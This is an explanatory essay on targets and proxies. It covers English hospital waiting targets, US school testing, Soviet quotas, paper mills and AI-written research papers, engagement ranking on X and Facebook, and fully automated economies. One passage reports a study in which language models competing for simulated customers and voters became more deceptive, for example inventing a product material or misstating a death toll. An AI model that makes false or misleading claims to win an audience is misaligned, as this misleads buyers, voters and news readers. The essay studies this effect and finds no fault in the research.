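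From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service got close to 70 per cent. The target seems to have had little effect until managers' careers depended on it.

Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of *gaming*, which means improving the figure without serving its purpose. Inspectors found signs that staff at about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

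The worst known harm was at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Patients' accounts suggest that the gains were real but smaller than the hospitals reported. In 2002–03, most hospitals claimed to have dealt with 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said this had happened to them. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent. The data had not been systematically audited, and Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could know how much of the improvement was genuine.

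Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, learned more by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had shared a health policy until 1999. Scotland then kept a 12-month limit on waiting times for several years, without publishing each hospital's results or threatening managers. Using records of individual admissions, they measured how much England changed between 1997 and 2004 and subtracted the change in Scotland, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out.

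| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 90 per cent of patients stayed within | 55 days shorter |
| Planned operations and other non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower (average rate 1.7%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack admissions | 2.1 percentage points lower (average rate 15.8%) |

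Part of the difference in waits arose because Scottish waits grew longer. Propper and colleagues take the similar trend in Wales and Northern Ireland as a sign of what would have happened in England without the targets. English patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer than they otherwise would have.

They also compared English hospitals with one another. Hospitals were under more pressure when a larger share of their patients was about to exceed the limit. Each extra percentage point led a hospital to admit nearly 1 per cent more people, suspend about 2 per cent more from the list and remove nearly 3 per cent more, although suspensions and removals involved far fewer people. Some of those patients may have moved away or become too ill for surgery, but managers under pressure evidently looked harder for reasons to take people off the list.

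The targets may not have caused the fall in deaths, since death rates were no lower at the English hospitals under the most pressure. But deaths did not rise, as they might have if managers had neglected the sickest patients. Death rates are a crude check because they don't count patients who went blind, and Propper and colleagues could not follow the people whom hospitals removed from their lists. The government was also spending more on health at the time. The results held after allowing for this, but the extra money probably made it easier to shorten waits honestly. For most patients waiting for an operation, the policy worked as intended.

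### Test scores and what pupils know

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in 2002, required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from about age 8 to 14. Schools where too few pupils reached the state's standard faced penalties that grew more severe each year.

Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated the law's effect in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). They compared the many states that already penalised schools for poor results, where the law changed little, with states that had no such system before. They used scores from a national test given to a sample of pupils across the country. Teachers have little reason to prepare for this test because it has no consequences for their schools.

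By 2007 the law had raised the mathematics scores of fourth-graders, who are about ten, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to just above the 59th percentile. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds also improved in mathematics, mainly those with low scores, but Dee and Jacob found no gain in reading at either age.

Scores on the tests used to judge schools can rise much faster than pupils' knowledge. The testing expert Daniel Koretz and three colleagues demonstrated this in 1991 in a large urban school district. When the district switched from one commercial mathematics test to another, its third-graders' average score immediately dropped by about half a school year, then climbed back to its old level over the next four years. Koretz's team then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and they scored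 about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Apparently, pupils had learned no more mathematics overall, and scores on the new test had risen because teachers had got used to it.

In the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's own high-stakes test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's scores on the national test did not rise.

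Some teachers cheated to raise their pupils' test scores. In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils who failed its tests and to put schools with very low reading scores on probation. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell the next, and where many pupils gave identical runs of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating became more common when more depended on the scores. In 2002 the city let them check their method by retesting more than a hundred classes under supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by roughly a grade level, while classes with large gains but no signs of cheating mostly kept them.

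Cheating on that scale can't account for most of Chicago's rising scores. In a separate 2005 study, Jacob found that scores on the city's own test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a state exam with little at stake. Schools placed more children in special education, and teachers gave less attention to science and social studies, as the model of workers with several tasks would predict. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach reported in 2010 that pupils near the pass mark had gained the most, while the weakest had gained little or nothing. An extra hour of teaching may be enough to get a child just below the pass mark over it, which raises the school's total, but probably won't be enough for a child far below it.

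American school accountability therefore produced one clear benefit, in younger children's mathematics, but it also inflated scores considerably. We know about both effects because there was a national test with no rewards attached to it.

### Soviet quotas, with and without the nails

The best-known story about Soviet planning is about a nail factory. When planners set its quota by number, it made masses of tiny, useless nails, and when they set the quota by weight, it made a few enormous ones. The story probably comes mainly from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, which showed a factory's monthly output as one gigantic nail. The economist Alec Nove described the cartoon to Western readers. The cartoon is good evidence that Soviet readers would recognise the problem, but not that any factory behaved this way.

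In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output in tons. Joseph Berliner interviewed former managers who had left the Soviet Union, and wrote in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) that managers routinely hid spare capacity, hoarded materials and let quality slip to meet the plan.

Managers also had a reason not to exceed their quotas by much. Planners based each year's quota on the previous year's output, so a large surplus would lead to a much harder quota the next year. Bevan and Hood quote Nove's remark that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105 per cent "but never 125 per cent". Planners could avoid this *ratchet effect* by giving every factory the same target, but then the best factories could meet it without trying. English ambulance services had a uniform target of 75 per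 cent, and they tended to reach it and go no further.

The most destructive cases involved food. In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party leader of the Ryazan region, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year, to 150,000 tons. The region met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other regions, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. The next year, with so few animals left, it could deliver only about 30,000 tons. In the early 1930s, officials had put the state's need for grain above the lives of the people who grew it. They took grain from starving villages to meet state quotas, and the resulting famine killed at least five million people across the Soviet Union.

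Measured output grew quickly for decades. Soviet steel production rose from about 4 million tons in 1928 to nearly 18 million in 1937, and Bevan and Hood credit the target system with industrialising a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War. Planners wanted steel, and a ton of steel is fairly easy to count and hard to fake. Targets worked much less well for goods whose value depended on fit, taste or reliability. Bevan and Hood cite Berliner for the widespread view that quality was chronically neglected from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

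It is hard to separate the effect of the targets from everything else about the Soviet economy, such as state ownership, fixed prices and repression. The official statistics are also suspect, because the people who supervised factories often had to meet the same targets. These supervisors had little reason to expose false reports and, according to Nove and Berliner, sometimes encouraged them.

### Counting papers when papers are cheap

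University appointments and promotions often depend on how much researchers have published, though official quotas are rare. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats a saying among computer scientists: "Deans can't read but they can count." Fortnow thinks counting papers encouraged researchers to split their work into the smallest publishable pieces well before AI could help them write it.

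Counting publications also created a market for fake ones. *Paper mills* are businesses that fabricate research papers and sell them to people who want to appear as authors. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that 107,800 biomedical papers published in 2023 were fake. That is 5.8 per cent of the total and 19 times the number that journals retracted that year. Most of the suspicious papers came from Chinese hospitals, where doctors have often needed publications to get promoted. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites a range of 1.5 to 5 per cent for research of all kinds. The estimates vary because nobody has a reliable way to recognise a well-made fake.

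Publishers have removed some suspected paper-mill articles. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 of them and closed 19 journals after buying the publisher Hindawi. Other researchers may waste months trying to build on a fake cancer paper.

AI has since made it much easier to write a paper, honest or not. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Scientists who adopted AI for drafting went on to produce 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex prose used to be a mild sign of a good paper, but in AI-assisted papers it is now a sign of a weaker one, so readers have lost a rough way to judge quality.

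Scientific output can rise without science itself changing much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases the claim in its title on an analysis of about 2.5 million papers from five broad fields, which looked partly at whether researchers were converging on fewer topics. But its data end in 2025, and AI tools have become far more capable since.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list on its website shows 1,665 for 2027. Before the deadline, when the conference's committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, it adopted experimental rules, which STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out.

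No author may appear on more than five submissions. Authors, previously anonymous to reviewers, must now give their names and agree to make their papers public. They may use AI if they disclose it. A human author must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn. Fewer than 1,665 papers may therefore still be under review.

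The committee expected more mediocre papers, but it was also concerned that AI now makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, agrees that papers written almost entirely by AI increasingly match the quality of those at major conferences. Some of the extra papers may therefore add to knowledge, but a long publication list has become poor evidence that its author understands the subject. Conferences also exist so that researchers can learn from each other, which is difficult if speakers can't answer questions about their proofs.

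The video is itself a proxy for understanding, and it could fail too. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) notes that faking a video of an author with AI is too expensive for now, though that may change. It also raises the concerns that judging videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers and that the five-paper limit will hurt students whose adviser is on many papers.

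ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has a bigger version of the same problem. By the STOC committee's figures, its submissions rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one on which nobody is qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members, although some were excellent. They admit that the new rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to lend their names to work they didn't do.

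A simpler response is to stop counting papers. Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees and funders already judge people on a few chosen papers. This takes more of a committee's time. As a department chair, Fortnow used to ask candidates for one paper, but isn't sure that someone always read it.

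### Where the targets helped

The clearest successes were shorter waits in England and better mathematics among American fourth-graders. Hospitals could improve their figures substantially by operating on more patients, and schools could do so by teaching more arithmetic, both of which the public wanted. Patients also dislike waiting in itself, so most would have been glad of a shorter wait even if it had done nothing for their health.

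A published paper is different because it is worth little without sound research behind it. When a convincing paper took months of work, counting papers was a crude but usable way to find productive scientists. Paper mills reduced the work for anyone willing to cheat, and AI has now reduced it for everyone. A target can therefore become worse over time, even if nobody changes it, because the shortcut becomes easier to take.

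Average gains can also hide the fact that some people were harmed or gained little. In England, people who needed follow-up appointments were among those who lost out, and in Chicago the weakest pupils gained least. Starving Soviet villagers had no way to make the planners listen. The Soviet armed forces had more power, because their inspectors in arms factories could refuse faulty weapons. Shoppers could only refuse to buy bad shoes, and by then the factory had often met its quota.

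None of these systems lost its purpose completely. Many doctors and teachers still cared about patients and pupils. In Braganza's simulation, that kind of concern was enough to stop the drift towards the proxy before it was complete. The authorities also revised their targets when the faults became obvious. England dropped the star ratings after 2005, though it kept limits on waiting, and Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. Even the Soviet government tried in 1965 to reward factories for sales and profit instead of gross output, although ministries soon went back to detailed quotas. If the proxies had fully replaced the original goals, nobody in charge would have had a reason to make these changes.

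Governments and supervisors were often slow to act on gaming, partly because good figures suited them. Bevan and Hood think that the British government chose to ignore gaming in its hospitals, and they compare this to the way Soviet supervisors went along with false reports. Problems were usually corrected only when someone who gained nothing from the figures got involved. Harm to eye patients at one hospital came to light because the hospital kept records of clinical incidents, and a parliamentary committee, which had no waiting-time target to meet, published what the records showed.

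## What do social media platforms show about engagement as a target?

Social media companies target *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. They record it each time someone looks at a post, much more often than a health ministry sees its hospitals' waiting times, and their software uses these records to choose what to show next. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why companies rely on engagement. They may want advertising revenue or contented users, but they have no good way to tell how showing one post to one person affects either, so they use engagement, which they can measure for every post.

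Companies do replace these measures when the faults become obvious. YouTube used to rank videos by how often people clicked on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to ranking them by how long it expected people to watch.

### From predictions to a score

X, formerly Twitter, says its ranking software is a model based on Grok, the company's AI, that predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the published code, counts about sixty of these predictions, including the chances that the user will reply, copy the link or block the author. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

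According to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X released its working weights on 13 August 2026. A like counted for 0.5 points, a reply for ten times as much and a copied link for forty times as much. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick gives the August weight for tapping "not interested" as −43.2.

Suppose a user could see either a friend's post about recovering from an operation or a stranger's post mocking people from the user's home town. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are invented.

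| Action | Weight | Friend's post: chance | Points | Stranger's post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.09 | 0.8% | −0.35 |
| Total | | | 0.26 | | 0.48 |

Suppose a platform ranks posts by how likely a user is to reply, and so puts a stranger's post above a friend's news. The user spends ten minutes arguing under the stranger's post and that evening wishes they had read the friend's news instead. The platform may have predicted the replies accurately, but it was wrong to treat a reply as a sign that the post was worth seeing.

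The penalty for "not interested" can correct this. If the chance of a user tapping "not interested" on the stranger's post were 1.4 per cent instead of 0.8, the friend's post would rank higher. But this depends on people pressing the button, and someone in the middle of an argument may not think to.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

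They model a user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets some value from each post until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
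- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user then goes on until a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each at a cost of *W*. This gives:

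- expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Type of content | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
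| Strongest pull the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The user views ten posts in each of the last two rows, but gains nothing in one and twice as much as in the first row in the other. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only *p*, the value that maximises use always leaves the user with no benefit. If the company goes any further, the user quits, so use would rise steadily until the user deleted the app.

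Content that hooks people may also be more valuable to them, so it isn't always bad for them. Suppose *q* stays at 0.8 while *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The benefit first rises to a peak of about 6.5, when the user views about six posts. Use peaks when the user views between 14 and 15 posts, and by then the benefit has fallen back to zero.

The model can't show how many people are in this position. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which Becker and Murphy would dispute. Someone who feels guilty about an hour of silly videos may still have enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that companies look at other data alongside the length of visits, because a longer visit could mean either more benefit or less.

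### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to choose a better measure in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook's main feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

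The company also had a less publicised reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents that recorded a fall in comments, likes and shares throughout 2017. Some staff feared that users might eventually leave. Metz, who also saw internal documents, describes a plan that the company quickly drew up that December in response.

The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for what people did with a post:

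| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, share without added text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or share, or confirming attendance at an event | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how well the people involved knew each other. One of the emoji reactions was an angry face, and Nieman Lab (2021) reported that it counted five times as much as a like.

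Some of the results were good. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users thought their feeds had got worse.

The company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told the researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. An incentive is enough to produce that shift, without the value capture that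 Nguyen describes.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a motive to complain, having just lost 13 per cent of its traffic, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They blamed the heavy weighting of shares, because false and abusive material was heavily overrepresented in shared posts. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook caused the divisions, but it doesn't address whether the new measure changed what parties posted.

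The data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to share. Facebook removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Zuckerberg had heard about the harm and still made the wider fix conditional on its effect on MSI, so MSI had become at least part of the goal Facebook was actually pursuing. It was not the whole goal, since the company had accepted a fall in time spent and had removed the boost where it thought false posts were most dangerous. By September 2020 it had also cut emoji reactions to between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 it began expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political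 posts.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Facebook surveyed users about the feed as a whole. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They mixed the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user first with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each one.

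The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent tweets, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

Milli and colleagues also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than unranked ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the site.

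One remedy would be to rank tweets by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets this way, the top ten were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose. But this was mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Some people may sincerely want a feed that insults their opponents, so a platform could serve a purpose its users endorse and still harm others. The feed improved when Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

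The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the ranking software had already picked half of them. Their volunteers were also younger and more likely to support the Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Does use show what people want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that people's behavior is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Nobody has to open X, and people often claim worthier tastes than they have. Defenders can also point to users' small overall preference for Twitter's ranked tweets. Critics have also sometimes blamed software for people's own choices. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, though many people had earlier thought that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

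The defender's argument is strongest for the decision to open the app. In the two-selves model, the user opens it only if they expect the visit to be worth their time overall. But a visit can be better than not going even if the last twenty minutes weren't worth having, or the company could have offered something better. In the table above, the user who views ten posts for no benefit opens the app as willingly as the user who gains ten.

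Surveys are also an imperfect guide, as the insults in the re-sorted feed suggest. For most tweets, surveys and engagement give roughly the same results, so it hardly matters which a company uses. They differ on political tweets, where a rise in use is poor evidence that users are getting what they would choose on reflection.

### Changing the feeds of 9,386 people

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on real users. Its 9,386 American volunteers installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and others added reliable news or posts that would appeal to both parties. A control group of 2,729 kept the normal feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election.

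| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between supporters of the two parties | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Gap in warmth towards own party and other party, on a 100-point scale | 1.5 points smaller |
| Quality of users' reported experiences | 0.038 standard deviations lower |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.2 minutes a day less |
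| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |

The gap in warmth has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The hostility index was one of ten main outcomes and passed only the usual 5 per cent significance test, so this result alone would be modest evidence. But Stray and colleagues note that Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction of 2.1 points in 2025, after showing people on X fewer hostile political posts for ten days.

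People spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X under the changed ranking. This is surprising because, if X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, any change should have reduced it. On X, at least, some of the hostility apparently wasn't increasing use.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly when the extension added news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Reducing hostility is also a target, and it can leave out things that users value. But the ranking that moved constructive posts up and abusive ones down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without clearly worsening users' experiences.

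Other experiments found no effect on hostility between parties. Researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed some users' feeds by showing posts in chronological order, removing shared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on users' political attitudes. In a study published in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds and found some effects on political opinions but none on hostility.

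These findings are strong evidence against the idea that engagement ranking by itself explains America's political divisions. They are weaker evidence that it does no harm, because each experiment changed what only some users saw. A few thousand Americans using a browser extension won't lead a Polish party to soften its posts. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, parties and publishers would have a reason to post different things. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would then be larger, but they couldn't test this. Their extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

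Social media can also harm people without changing their attitudes. Someone can waste an evening arguing with strangers, for example, and still hold the same opinions the next morning.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Posts that win attention now often come from AI. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, sell products, campaign for election candidates and post about news stories.

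In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by another AI with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on products it hadn't seen. This is a very simple form of selection because the training neither rewarded nor punished honesty, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

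Another AI checked the messages against the product descriptions, biographies and news articles. The table shows results for the second method, with deception measured by false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Wins above 50%, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
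| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A news post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

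The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the increase from Qwen, which was trained with a different method. Competing for an audience evidently doesn't always reward deception, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's news posts won more readers while becoming more accurate.

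Real people also preferred the trained version of Llama, choosing its pitch over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56 per cent. But neither they nor the simulated customers ever received the product. In a real shop, a buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and American law forbids deceptive selling. Someone who reads a wrong death toll may never find out. We should therefore expect more of this kind of deception in news and politics than in shops, although El and Zou did not test that. Most of the messages were still accurate after training, and today's models are far more capable, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that deception rose without anyone asking for it.

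AI is also changing how platforms rank posts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* warns that X's code is less transparent than it looks, because the Grok-based model learned what to promote from past likes, replies and reposts. The institute expects this to favour populist and right-wing accounts, which attract a disproportionate share of such responses. It bases this on how X trained the model, not on measurements of what users see. Published weights can't confirm or refute this, since they show how much a predicted reply counts but not why the model predicts one.

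The same technology may help X deal with people who exploit its measure. According to Mick, X began using AI in late 2026 to label posts that fish for replies. X says that a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies, but part of the code is private, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force. When Facebook announced in 2018 that comments would count for more, it also promised in the same announcement to demote posts that goad people into commenting.

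## Can production keep growing with no one to consume it?

A badly run hospital still has patients, and users who get nothing from an app can delete it. In most economic models, too, firms produce things because somebody wants to consume them. A few models have no consumers, and in some of these production continues anyway. This section begins with the opposite case, in which machines do all the work but still serve people.

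### When every machine works for a buyer

The standard argument that markets serve people is the *first welfare theorem*. *Dynamic efficiency in world economy* (Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani, 2018) lists three conditions for it: there is a market for everything people care about, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and people always want a little more of something. When these hold, a competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody can have more without somebody else having less. Even the invented village where ten households do all the spending may be efficient in this sense.

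The theorem doesn't depend on people doing the work. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to study an economy in which machines do all the work. The economy has a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. Nature supplies the raw materials. Whatever the processes don't use up goes on sale to people, and the aim is to maximize the market value of what they buy.

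Some goods, such as engines that go straight into cars, never reach the shops and so have no market price. Kantorovich showed how to work out a *shadow price* for each. No small change can improve a production plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

Suppose nature supplies 100 tonnes of ore a day. One process turns a tonne of ore into an engine. Another turns an engine and another tonne of ore into a car, which sells for £20,000. The best plan is to make 50 cars. For both processes to break even, an engine must cost the same as a tonne of ore, and the two together must cost £20,000, so each is worth £10,000. A third process that turned ore into statues nobody wanted would lose £10,000 on every tonne, so it would stay idle.

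A closed production loop that uses up any scarce material and sells nothing to people would also have to run at least one of its processes at a loss at these prices.

This result is reassuring, but McAllester builds people into the model by making their purchases the objective. McAllester also sets aside the greater influence of rich buyers, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The result also describes a single moment, while a real economy would have to adjust step by step as technology changed. McAllester leaves open whether the procedure steering those adjustments would keep aiming at what people buy.

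Buying could also go wrong when people let AI shop for them, a case that *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers. If each buyer is small and the AI's mistakes cancel out, prices still reflect what people want. But if many shopping agents favour the same marketplace, or sellers learn to manipulate them, prices reflect those wants less accurately. Every production process could then break even at prices that don't match what people want.

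### A loop of steel and robots

In the openly speculative essay *Ascended Economy* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines removing people from an economy one at a time. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

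The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and show all the usual signs of growth, without benefiting anyone.

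Alexander's smallest example has two companies. One makes mining robots from steel and sells them for money or more steel. The other uses the robots to mine steel and sells it for money or more robots. They could trade with each other forever, like Marx's merchant but without a final customer.

Suppose that robots mine steel and use all of it to build more robots. Each robot mines three units before it wears out, and building a new one takes two. A hundred robots then mine 300 units, enough to build 150 robots, so the number of robots grows by half each generation. If people take a share *c* of the steel, the number is multiplied by 1.5(1 − *c*) each generation instead.

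| Share of steel going to people | Growth factor | Robots after ten periods | Steel for people in period 1 | Steel for people in period 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 5,767 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 2,011 | 30 | 603 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 619 | 60 | 372 |
| One third | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Growth stops when people take a third of the steel, and if they take more, the robots die out. But people can gain by taking less. Those who take a tenth get much less at first than those who take a third, but more from the sixth period on. Growth is useless to people only in the first row, which is also where it is fastest.

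### The fastest possible growth

The mathematician John von Neumann studied economies like this one in the 1930s. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (Neumann, 1971), a reprint of that work, producers make goods from other goods, sometimes in a circle. Von Neumann wanted to know which processes would run, how fast the economy could expand, and what prices and interest rate would go with that growth.

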